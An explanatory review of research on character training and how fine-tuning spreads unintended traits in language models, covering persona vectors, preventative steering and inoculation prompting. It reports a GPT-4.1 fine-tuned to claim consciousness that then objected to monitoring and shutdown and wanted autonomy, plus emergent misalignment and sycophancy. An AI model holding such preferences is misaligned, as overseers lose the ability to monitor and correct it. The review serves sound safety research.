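Removing the reward and filtering the data should reduce goblin mentions, but neither would stop the effects of another reward from spreading beyond its intended condition. Zhao and colleagues tested a more general remedy: they penalized the model during training for changing how it responds without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high.

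The day before OpenAI's post, Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of the habit in models trained after the fixes.

### Why a countable word was easier to trace

OpenAI could use a text search to find the word "goblin" in users' conversations, responses generated during training and fine-tuning data, without having a person or another model judge each answer. Because the word is normally rare, even a small absolute increase stood out.

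Suppose one response in 10,000 mentions a goblin. A search of a million responses finds 100, and after a 175% rise it finds 275, a difference far too large to be chance. Now suppose an equally rare attitude, such as condescension, rises by the same percentage, and a language model has to detect it. If this judge catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other responses, it reports about 10,100 cases before the rise and 10,270 after. That increase is less than 2%, and a slight change in the judge's error rate could produce it or hide it.

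OpenAI needed months to find the cause, even though it could search for the word "goblin." No evaluation had flagged the word, and the first check included it only because one researcher had happened to notice it.

The complaint that prompted that check was that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI reports how often the model used particular words, but not whether it had become more familiar with users or which part of training might have caused this. If the Nerdy reward favoured playful answers in general, a chattier, more familiar manner could have spread to ordinary conversations in the same way as the goblin metaphors. Filtering the training data for creature words would not remove answers written in that manner that mentioned no creatures.

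## Character training and the traits that its authors did not choose

OpenAI described the Nerdy personality in a short prompt, and the model added a habit nobody had asked for. Character training usually starts from a fuller description that covers values as well as style, but no description can mention every trait a model might show. Large AI companies publish few details of how they do character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*, along with a test of which traits change.

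### From a written constitution to a trained character

Character training begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. They trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, three small models that had already been trained as assistants.

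The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, had the constitution in its system prompt and instructions to embody it. The student answered the same questions without seeing the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies. Leaving out two extra terms, which they included for stability and better generalization, the loss for one pair is:

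−ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the teacher's reply and y⁻ is the student's. A reply's probability under the student is π during training and π₀ before training. The function σ turns a number into a probability, and β, which was 0.1, sets the scale. The loss falls as the teacher's reply becomes more likely relative to the student's.

This loss rewards every difference between the two replies, including differences that come from GLM's own tendencies rather than the constitution. A Llama model that learns to be loving from GLM's answers may therefore also learn to write more like GLM. A control in which GLM answered without any constitution would show how much of the change comes from GLM itself.

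In the last step, introspection, the student writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune the student on all 12,000 texts so that it learns finer details of the character than the constitution contains.

Nobody chooses those details in advance. A Llama model with the nonchalant character wrote in its biography that it followed "eight guiding principles", although its constitution had ten statements. It also wrote that some people valued the "safe spaces" it created for difficult topics, which the constitution doesn't mention. Training on such texts can turn an invented detail into a trait. The goblin habit may have reached later models in a similar way, but in character training the researchers want the model to elaborate.

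Introspection also makes the character more persistent. Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question, then prompted a trained model to continue the answer with "Tell me more". They measured how well a classifier could recognise the intended character in the continuation. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained with distillation only and 0.86 to 0.95 for models also trained with introspection. Any unwanted traits that come with the character may be just as persistent.

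### Which traits moved

Asking a model to describe its own personality is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues tested what it chose to do. They drew two traits at random from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and GLM judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices they calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players. With scores R_A and R_B, the probability that the model picks trait A over trait B is:

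1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If "supportive" scores 1,100 and "arrogant" scores 900, the model picks "supportive" about 76% of the time.

Both the loving constitution and the "flourishing" constitution, which describes a candid assistant devoted to humanity's welfare, made Llama less inclined to choose arrogance and similar traits, though neither mentions arrogance. The flourishing model became more focused on ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving model became gentler and more contemplative. The malicious model chose to be more argumentative and less remorseful. Its constitution called for subtle influence that appears calm and rational, so its authors didn't ask for a more argumentative model and might not have wanted one.

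Maiya and colleagues take the decline of opposing traits as a sign that the model learned the spirit of the constitution and not just the letter. The fact that the opposing traits were the ones that fell does support this. But Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise, and a lower score doesn't show that the model would display the trait less often in ordinary use. The test also measures which of two named traits a model picks when it has to choose, and a model that seldom picks "sycophantic" may still agree with a user's mistake.

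The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training on ten statements about kindness seems to have determined the order of most of the 144 traits. Some of the agreement may come from GLM, though, because all three models learned from it and it also judged their choices. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity.

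They conclude that only the malicious character noticeably reduced the models' abilities, but their figures include an exception. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Both drops are several times the standard error of 1.2 points. Gentleness is unlikely to be the cause, since accuracy fell about as much with the flourishing character, which is committed to hard truths, as with the gentle, loving one. Llama's accuracy fell 3 points with the flourishing character and half a point with the loving one, while Gemma's rose slightly with both.

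### Training for caution about risk

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had a more precise target and measured more of the side effects. They wanted agents that are cautious with their own resources. If such an agent were misaligned, it should prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling.

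They defined the intended preference with a utility function that economists call constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the agent's gain in dollars and α, set to 0.01, determines how cautious it is. A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of −(0.5e^(−1) + 0.5), or −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38, so the agent should take a sure $40 instead. But it should turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600, which is worth about $138 to it. The aim is moderate caution, so an agent that always chose the safe option would fail.

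The researchers wrote 12 versions of a constitution with this preference, all of which included eight core statements. Under one of these statements, the agent was to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow users' preferences when handling theirs. The researchers trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters on 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to accept a raise at a less secure job. Each model, the student, answered without a constitution in its prompt. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt and assigned a probability to each token of the answer. Training raised the student's probability for tokens that the teacher had rated more probable than the student had. Because teacher and student were the same model, the student couldn't pick up another model's habits, as a student could in Open Character Training.

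In the test, models chose between gambles with stated probabilities, a format absent from the training questions. The table shows how often each model chose the option that suits the target preference, before and after training. For each model, it uses the constitution that worked best when the model's own money was at stake.

| Model | Own money | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
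| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 37% → 54% | 39% → 33% | 45% → 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 19% → 75% | 16% → 32% | 23% → 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 29% → 43% | 28% → 28% | 32% → 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 23% → 81% | 15% → 15% | 21% → 26% |

The preference carried over well to GPU hours, but the constitution lists computing power as one of the agent's resources, and some training questions were about allocating it. Lives are a better test of unintended spread because the constitution doesn't mention them. The effect on lives was small or absent except in Gemma-4-12B.

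The last column is harder to interpret because Dhoot and colleagues score caution with a user's money as success, while under their constitution the model should follow the user's own attitude to risk. If a user hasn't asked for caution, a rise in this column is arguably a side effect. Gemma-4-31B mostly kept its caution to its own resources, as the constitution specifies, but Gemma-4-12B also became much more cautious with other people's money.

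### Side effects of the cautious character

Gemma-4-31B also became timid after training, although one of the core statements in its constitution was "I am risk-averse, not timid". When asked what share of a budget to put into a favourable gamble, it answered zero every time, although the best answer ranged from 8% to 69%. On 64 other questions where the right choice was to accept a gamble, it accepted none. The original model accepted all 64, with or without the constitution in its prompt, so the timidity came from the training and not from the wording of the constitution. The trained model also answered the budget questions in about two tokens, although the constitution required it to write out a calculation first.

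Among the side effects, Dhoot and colleagues emphasise a stronger preference for myopic reward, meaning a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This preference rose in all four models. They also trained each model on other constitutions as controls, which help to show what caused the rise. One described an agent that seeks risk, and another described the keeper of a small-town mineral museum and contained nothing about risk or resources. The table shows how often the models chose the earlier reward, with the results for the risk-averse constitutions averaged over all 12.

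| Model | Original | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking | Museum keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 3% | 6% |

In the Gemma models, risk-averse training increased myopia, risk-seeking training reduced it, and training on the museum keeper character hardly changed it. This is good evidence that risk aversion and myopia are linked. A plausible reason is that a later reward is less certain, so a character who dislikes risk would prefer a sooner one. In the Qwen models, training on the museum keeper increased myopia about half as much as risk-averse training did, which suggests that much of the increase came from training on a character, whatever its attitude to risk.

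As a side effect, the museum keeper raised the models' scores on a set of questions about wealth-seeking by 12 to 23 percentage points, while the risk-averse constitutions barely changed them. The direction is hard to interpret, because in Gemma-4-31B the risk-seeking constitution lowered the same score from 81% to 27%, even though it includes the statement "There is no such thing as enough for me". The questions may not measure a desire for wealth very well, but the size of the shift shows that a constitution can strongly affect answers on a subject it never mentions.

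### Training a model to claim consciousness

Training a model to make a single claim about what it is can also change its preferences. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), a related study, the model then said that it disliked having its reasoning monitored, was sad about being shut down, wanted autonomy and lasting memory, and deserved moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The model remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

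Chua and colleagues call this group of preferences the consciousness cluster. They found weaker shifts in the same directions in other models. GPT-4.1 shifted much further when a system prompt told it to act as if it were conscious, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 expressed similar preferences without the fine-tuning, although they said they were unsure whether they were conscious. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's training may have produced those preferences separately.

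One alternative explanation is that the training answers, which GPT-4.1 had not written, changed its behaviour for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Chua pointed out in a later comment that the researchers had also trained a control on short answers in the same format that did not claim consciousness. He agreed that more evidence would be useful. He also warned anyone repeating the experiment to keep preferences out of the training answers. If a model learns to say that it feels angry when someone shuts it down, its later objections to shutdown don't show whether claiming to be conscious led to them.

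A reader commenting on *Consciousness Cluster* argued that the preferences weren't new, because GPT-4.1 already had moral views about how people should treat a conscious being and applied them to itself after training. The reader proposed asking the original model to rate, from −5 to 5, how good it would be for a conscious AI to have lasting memory, more autonomy or less monitoring. If those ratings matched the fine-tuned model's preferences, training would have changed one belief, and the rest would follow from moral reasoning it already had.

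This would explain the link, but the link would still matter, because a developer who wanted a model only to talk more openly about its inner life could still get one that objects to monitoring. If this explanation is right, developers could also anticipate the linked preferences more easily by asking the original model for them.

Although the model stayed cooperative overall, some of its specific behaviors may have changed. *When AI Says It Feels* describes fine-tuning on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, and separately measuring sycophancy, accuracy under pressure from a user's opinion, and willingness to revise an answer. The three measures didn't change together, and the pattern depended on the base model.

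### What a narrow rule may teach about character

Anthropic's persona selection model offers one account of why a change in one place spreads. On this view, each training example is evidence about which of the characters learned in pretraining is answering. We can write this as Bayes' rule:

P(character | replies) ∝ P(character) × P(replies | character)

Anthropic had already applied similar reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that Claude, in learning this rule, might also conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and that this attitude could affect conversations on any subject.

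Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose that before training, the model treats an attentive character as 80% likely and a self-protective one as 20% likely. When a referral wouldn't help the user, the attentive character makes one 10% of the time and the self-protective character 90% of the time. After one training example with an unhelpful referral, the self-protective character is 69% likely, and after two it is 95% likely. Both characters make a referral when it would help, so those examples change nothing, and all the harm comes from examples that apply the rule where a caring person would have broken it.

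Training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate these probabilities, so the formula is an analogy. The best evidence for the analogy is still emergent misalignment, which seems to depend on the intent that insecure code implies.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote half of their constitutions as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", and half as procedures that begin with phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". They suggest that a statement of identity is evidence about the character, while a procedure applies only to certain situations. In Gemma-4-31B, the identity versions led to the intended choices about money 80% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the procedures. In Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 80% and 74%.

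In the Gemma models, the identity versions did not also strengthen the side effects. The preference for myopic reward averaged about 26% with identity statements and 25% with procedures in the larger model, and 35% and 52% in the smaller one. In the two Qwen models, it was 3 to 6 points higher with identity statements. These results favour describing a character, at least in some models. They don't test Anthropic's worry directly, because none of the procedures required the model to act against anyone's interests.

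### Specify the whole character or change as little as possible?

If training on one trait changes what kind of character a model has, a developer could try to choose the entire character. The main argument for doing so is that training can change traits that the description leaves out. Maiya and colleagues found that three models with quite different preferences ranked 144 traits in much the same order after training on a short description of a loving assistant. Associations in text, the teacher's habits or the model's own introspection may have determined the traits that the description omitted, so a developer who specifies more traits has more control over the result.

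A fuller description can also show the model how its traits fit together. A rule about emotional topics can't anticipate every conversation, but a character who cares about the person's long-term interests has a reason to recommend a therapist in one case and listen in another. Anthropic relies on this argument in Claude's constitution, where it generally prefers explaining its values and cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules.

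The opposing view is that developers should change as little as possible because nobody can check a whole character. The 144 traits used by Maiya and colleagues form 10,296 pairs, so even 25,000 comparisons cover each pair only two or three times, and the results apply to one model, one constitution and one form of prompt. Changing a few words of the constitution could mean repeating the whole test, and the traits that matter most may not be on the list. Dhoot and colleagues warn against deploying risk-averse training as a safety measure before researchers understand links such as the one between risk aversion and myopic reward.

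A detailed description of the wanted character also doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Gemma-4-31B became timid after training on a constitution that ruled timidity out. By contrast, it is easy to test whether a model follows a narrow rule. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that it is harder to manipulate a model into breaking them. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

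The minimal approach can fail because training toward a small target can still cause a large change. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on code, yet its answers on other subjects changed, and the museum-keeper constitution shifted answers about money. To keep a change small, a developer needs technical safeguards that limit what training can alter, as well as a modest goal. Developers still have good reason to check each change, even if the effects of narrow training can spread.

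### Warm, or warm and willing to disagree

Suppose a developer wants a warmer assistant. A user who has just lost her job mistakenly believes that she no longer owes tax on what she earned earlier in the year, and she writes that she is relieved. A warm reply could share her relief, or it could sympathise and then correct her. If the developer specifies only warmth, both replies fit that specification.

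More warm examples wouldn't settle whether the model's character is an accommodating friend or a frank one if, like the Oxford data, they fit both about equally well. Examples in which a warm reply corrects the user would help more. In another calculation with invented numbers, the accommodating friend is 70% likely at first and the frank one 30%. If the accommodating friend would write such a correction 20% of the time and the frank friend 90% of the time, three examples raise the probability of the frank friend to over 97%.

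Open Character Training's comparison of its two kind characters is the closest thing to a real test of the argument for a whole character. The loving constitution calls for validating feelings, avoiding "harshness or judgment" and showing unconditional regard, but it contains nothing about correcting mistakes. The flourishing constitution also expresses love for humanity, but adds that being likable doesn't imply good character and that the assistant is willing to disagree with views it considers factually mistaken. The flourishing model was less inclined toward sycophancy, as expected if that argument is right.

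However, the flourishing constitution has 15 statements, many of them about harm, ethics and long-term risks to humanity, so we can't attribute the difference to its statements about disagreement. The model was also less gentle than the loving one, and some of the reduction in sycophancy may have made it less warm. Its willingness to tell hard truths didn't improve its scores on TruthfulQA. A supporter of minimal change could fairly object that the longer description altered many things at once and nobody knows which mattered.

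In the tax example, that supporter would instead have the developer reword existing replies to sound kinder, keep every correction, train briefly and then check that the model still corrects people. OpenAI's change to GPT-5's personality in August 2025 was similarly modest. A slight enough change in tone may give the model little reason to infer a new character. But the Oxford rewrites were also supposed to keep the facts unchanged, and the warm models were still more likely to agree with false beliefs, so the method depends on the final check.

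A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train one model on the loving constitution and another on the same constitution with one more statement, that the assistant tells people kindly when they are mistaken. A third model, whose extra statement is on an unrelated subject, could show the effect of length alone. The training conversations would need to include users with false beliefs, or the new statement would never apply. The researchers would then measure warmth and the correction of mistakes separately, including with users who are sad. Measuring only sycophancy, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5 system card, could make a colder model look like a success.

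The case for specifying both traits is stronger in this example. Developers already know that warmth and disagreement can conflict, and examples that combine them give the model information that warm examples alone don't. The combined prompt's results in *FIGS* suggest that a model can at least manage both. This doesn't mean a developer should write 15 statements when two would do, since each added statement may be linked to other traits.

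Specifying both traits works only if the developer knows which second trait to add. Someone training a model to be cautious with money would probably think to rule out timidity, as Dhoot and colleagues did, but might not think of patience until a test showed the model had started choosing smaller, earlier rewards.

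## Predicting and limiting unwanted trait changes

A developer who doesn't know which second trait to specify can train the model and then test it for many traits, but each attempt requires a training run. Forecasts based on how traits relate to one another, in people or inside the model, have not been good enough to replace this testing. Developers can also measure the training data before using it.

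### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed this approach in *Persona vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a trait direction that comes from contrasting system prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the same method to build vectors for sycophancy and hallucination:

1. Write one system prompt that encourages the trait and another that only asks the model to be helpful.
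2. Have the model answer questions under both prompts, and filter the answers so that one set shows the trait and the other doesn't.
3. Record the activations at every layer and average them within each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives one vector per layer.

To score a dataset, a developer runs its answers through the model without training on them and measures how far the activations lie along the vector. If v is the vector scaled to length 1, hᵢ the average activation over answer i, and n the number of answers, the dataset's projection is:

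(h₁ · v + h₂ · v + … + hₙ · v) / n

Suppose a set of warm replies has a projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy vector, and the original replies to the same questions have a projection of 1.9. The warm replies are 1.2 higher, so training on them may make the model more sycophantic.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much the model then showed the trait. This correlation describes models after training. To predict trait changes before training, Chen and colleagues proposed using the training data's projections onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets, and *Knowingly Wrong* shows where this method fails.

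### Why one threshold does not work

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, none of them harmful in itself. They graded the answers on five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Training on false answers could make a model broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code does. In Qwen3.6-27B, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and over 60% after training on the worst.

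The four subjects and five levels gave 20 datasets. Before any training, the researchers ran each dataset through a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and projected it onto eight persona vectors. Within each subject, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) rose as the answers became more wrong. For dishonesty, the median rank correlation across the four subjects was 0.80.

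When the researchers pooled all 20 datasets, the correlation between the projections and the misalignment measured after training was only 0.05 for dishonesty, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. The dishonesty projection predicted misalignment poorly because its baseline differs by subject. For answers about sports, it rose as the answers became more wrong but stayed below zero.

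An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a developer who sets a single threshold for every dataset.

| Training answers | Sports projection | Trivia projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mildly wrong | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Very wrong | −0.3 | 1.2 |

A threshold of 0 flags all the trivia answers, including the correct ones, and passes all the sports answers, including the worst. A threshold of 0.9 passes the correct trivia answers but still passes the worst sports answers. The developer could instead subtract the projection of the correct answers in each subject. In both subjects, the mildly wrong answers then score 0.3 and the worst score 0.9, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them.

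That correction requires a suitable comparison set, such as correct answers to every question, but a developer who already had those would train on them instead. Style training is easier, because a developer who rewrites replies to sound warmer still has the originals for comparison.

Switching to machiavellianism because it had the highest correlation of the eight traits would be risky, since a different trait might rank highest in the next experiment. With 20 datasets, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, and the datasets within a subject aren't independent.

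### The same falsehood in two framings

Projections may miss what matters even with matched comparison sets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts that the model already knew and wrote two sets of answers denying each one. For Brexit, both sets claimed that Remain won the 2016 referendum. For one set, the researchers told the model writing the answers to rely on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent description of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training.

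The version written under orders caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two versions had similar projections on most traits after subtracting those of matched true answers. Both scored higher than the true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected the falsehood but not how much misalignment it would cause. Text filters did worse. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, compared with 76% of a dataset of bad medical advice.

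Sycophancy was the one trait that differed between the versions. For all seven facts that the researchers examined this way, the answers written under orders scored higher on it, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the vector was measuring the compliant tone of those answers rather than whatever causes misalignment, but they can't tell from their data.

The model's own probabilities gave a better forecast. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability Qwen3.6-27B gave to the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. Within each subject, the lower this probability was, the more misaligned the model became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. On the first set, the slope was also similar across subjects, which a common threshold requires. But this forecast works only for data that make factual claims.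 A sympathetic reply isn't true or false, so the method has no obvious equivalent for warmth.

### Preventative steering

A developer who expects fine-tuning to produce an unwanted trait can try to block it with preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues also introduced. The developer adds the trait's persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes the vector before anyone uses the model. If the training replies are sycophantic, the added vector already makes the model more sycophantic, so its weights need to change less to match those replies.

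Suppose the training replies lie 5 units further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced those 5 units. If the developer adds 3 units during training, the weights have to produce only 2, and if the developer adds 5, they have to produce none. Adding 8 would train the weights to move 3 units in the opposite direction, leaving the model less sycophantic than before training.

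The same arithmetic predicts that the model will learn less of the wanted trait when it overlaps with the unwanted one. If the vectors for sycophancy and warmth have a cosine of 0.4, adding 5 units of sycophancy during training also adds 2 units of warmth, so the weights learn 2 units less warmth.

Something similar seems to happen when a model learns new facts. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more on other questions. Preventative steering with the hallucination vector returned hallucination to its original level but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 79%. Chen and Arditi call this a minor side effect, though it tripled the error rate from 7% to 21%. Accuracy probably fell because the vector captures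 a willingness to state unfamiliar things, which a model also needs for new facts. Ordinary steering, which subtracts the vector while the finished model runs, cut accuracy to 37%.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical answers that didn't encourage any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, as one might expect when a developer adds more of a trait than the data contain. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

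But MMLU doesn't measure refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked refusals in three models. After training on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100% of tests. For the strongest steering, the table shows how much of the trait remained and how the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, changed compared with no steering.

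| Model | Sycophancy left | Attack success | Hallucination left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 8% → 12% | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 20% → 14% | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% → 48% | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect was welcome, but it still shows that the traits were linked. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, since attacks on the unsteered Llama succeeded 61% of the time after that training, compared with 8% after the sycophancy training. Steering may have mostly prevented this damage. Tang and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeeded before any fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether steering only restored the original refusals or strengthened them further.

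Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in every model at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score on the StrongREJECT test fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on the test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

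Tang and colleagues also suppressed the traits much less than Chen and Arditi did. They used data designed to teach the trait, and they steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the request afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

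Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the answers put less pressure on the model to change in general. The standard training loss pushes up the score of each token in a training answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.1. Capital letters remain as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

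The instruction has to describe the trait, but a broad description can be enough. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One of these contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so the method can work even when the training answers don't show the unwanted trait.

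Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to an arithmetic problem and the model praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the steps. The user was always right in training, so the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most instructions that presented the user as correct reduced this tendency, but they usually also slightly lowered accuracy on the same kind of problem.

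The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left sycophantic agreement unchanged or increased it. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have separate directions, so a developer has to name the right form of sycophancy in the instruction.

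Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly brings out the unwanted trait. In four of their experiments, how strongly an instruction brought out the trait correlated with how well it worked (0.57 to 0.90). The rule is harder to apply to dangerous traits, because a model may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice or misalignment often failed to produce either. It proposes that during training, the developer attach a small set of added weights that already express the trait, then remove them afterward.

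An inoculated model can still be easily prompted to show the unwanted trait. When Tan and colleagues told an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, it gave misaligned answers, although that prompt had not appeared in training. Preventative steering may have an advantage here. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, repeated the arithmetic experiment with both methods. Steering left the model less sycophantic than inoculation did, including when they put the inoculation prompt back. But a commenter pointed out that this depended on building the steering vector from prompts close to the training task. With a vector built from more general prompts, steering did worse than inoculation.

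The commenter also questioned the results on emergent misalignment, where the untreated models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time on a test of eight questions. With so few questions, a fall to zero is weak evidence of which method is better. Inoculation also has the practical advantage of changing only text, so it works with models that developers can fine-tune but whose internals they can't access.

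### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues mention two earlier methods that intervene on a model's activations during training. One is preventative steering, and the other, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is concept ablation fine-tuning. It removes the unwanted direction instead of adding to it. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

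The model then has to learn to fit the answers without using the direction, which the developer restores after training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar method, fine-tuning guided by a sparse autoencoder, to protect refusals, but their method removes directions from the weight updates.

Ablation should have a similar drawback to preventative steering, because removing the sycophancy direction also removes any part of warmth that lies along it. Ablation also can't block a trait that the model expresses through another direction.

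### Rewards and data that cover both traits

A developer can also train for the wanted trait and against the unwanted one at the same time. In reinforcement learning, this means adding a reward signal that penalises the unwanted trait, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in GPT-5. A penalty for sycophancy could also penalise enthusiasm.

In supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent is to include examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied how few of these examples a developer needs. They built datasets in which 95% of the answers showed both traits and 5% showed only the wanted one. Ordinary inoculation puts a request for the unwanted trait in front of every example, so the model never sees the wanted trait without that request and may learn to show the wanted trait only when the request is present.

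Their method, stratified inoculation, leaves the request out of the clean examples and gives them varied ordinary prompts instead. It also repeats them until they fill a quarter of the training. The researchers tested it with six pairs of traits in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters:

| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy |
| Writing in French | Capital letters |
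| Confidence about what it knows | Poetic style |
| Giving historical context | Dangerous advice on extreme sports |
| Using technical terms | Harmful financial advice |
| Advice that depends on conditions | Dangerous medical advice |

In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often under the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with standard inoculation but worse than with their own method.

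The clean examples have to show the wanted trait. In the French test, when the clean answers showed neither trait, the model wrote hardly any more French than before training. Mistaking mixed answers for clean ones made the model show much more of the unwanted trait, while needlessly inoculating clean answers did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an answer should therefore treat it as mixed and inoculate it.

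Training only on clean answers still kept the unwanted trait out better across the full range of ordinary prompts, so the method is for developers who can't get enough clean answers. Someone training a model to be warm could reserve the 5% for replies that warmly correct a user's mistake. But in these experiments the researchers had deliberately put the unwanted trait in the answers. If a warm model's sycophancy comes from associations it already had, the warm replies may contain little to inoculate against, and the clean examples would have to provide most of the protection.

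### Warm replies to disagreeable users

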